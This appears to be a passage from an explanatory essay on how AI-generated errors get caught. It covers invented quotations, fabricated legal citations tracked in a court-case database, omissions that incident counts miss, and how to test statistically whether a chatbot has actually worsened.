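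Earlier that year, Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI, lost his job after publishing invented quotations in a story about an AI agent. Axios doesn't say who discovered that the quotations were invented or how long that took.

A false quotation is easier to expose than most silent edits because the person quoted knows what they said. If a chatbot changes a pump inspector's "may be worn" to "is worn" inside quotation marks, the inspector can object. If it makes the same change in a paraphrase, the inspector may not care enough to complain. If it drops the inspector's most important warning from the article, readers have no quotation to check. The inspector might notice, but could easily assume an editor cut it for length.

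Court filings have an even better safeguard, because anyone can look up whether a cited case exists. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of more than 1,400 cases from the past three years in which courts dealt with AI errors. Scientific American reports that growth seemed exponential in late 2025 but then levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. The count depends on how many errors courts discover and write about, so the levelling off doesn't necessarily mean that lawyers became more careful.

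Being caught with one invented citation does not always stop a lawyer from using more. An Alabama lawyer learned that one of his citations was invented and promised not to repeat the mistake, but according to a judge, he then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

Neither the database nor the news reports can show whether omissions are rare. Suppose an AI-written brief leaves out a real decision that weakens the client's argument. The other side may find and cite that decision, but would have no particular reason to suspect that software left it out. The court would probably treat the gap as weak research, so the omission would not enter a database of AI errors. Incident collections therefore overrepresent false statements, and include only the ones that somebody noticed.

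### Complaints that a chatbot has become worse

Users also complain that a chatbot's answers have become worse. Such a complaint could be an early sign of a real fault. The provider might have changed the model or its settings, or begun sending some requests to a weaker model, without telling anyone. But a run of bad answers can also happen by chance.

Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of requests, and each user makes 20 requests a day. Even if the chatbot hasn't changed, about 13% of users will see four or more failures on a given day, at least twice the average. Among a million users, about 130,000 could sincerely report a decline.

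A better test is to save a set of requests, run them again later, and have graders score both sets of answers without knowing the dates. This would take about 200 requests each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%. The graders would need a list of what each answer should include, or they could miss the same omissions as ordinary users.

The average can still hide a serious fault that affects few people. If the provider sends 2% of requests to a model that fails half the time, the overall failure rate rises only from 10% to 10.8%. A test of 200 requests would almost certainly miss this increase, although the affected users would be right to complain. A label showing which model wrote each answer would let users and researchers compare the two models' answers.
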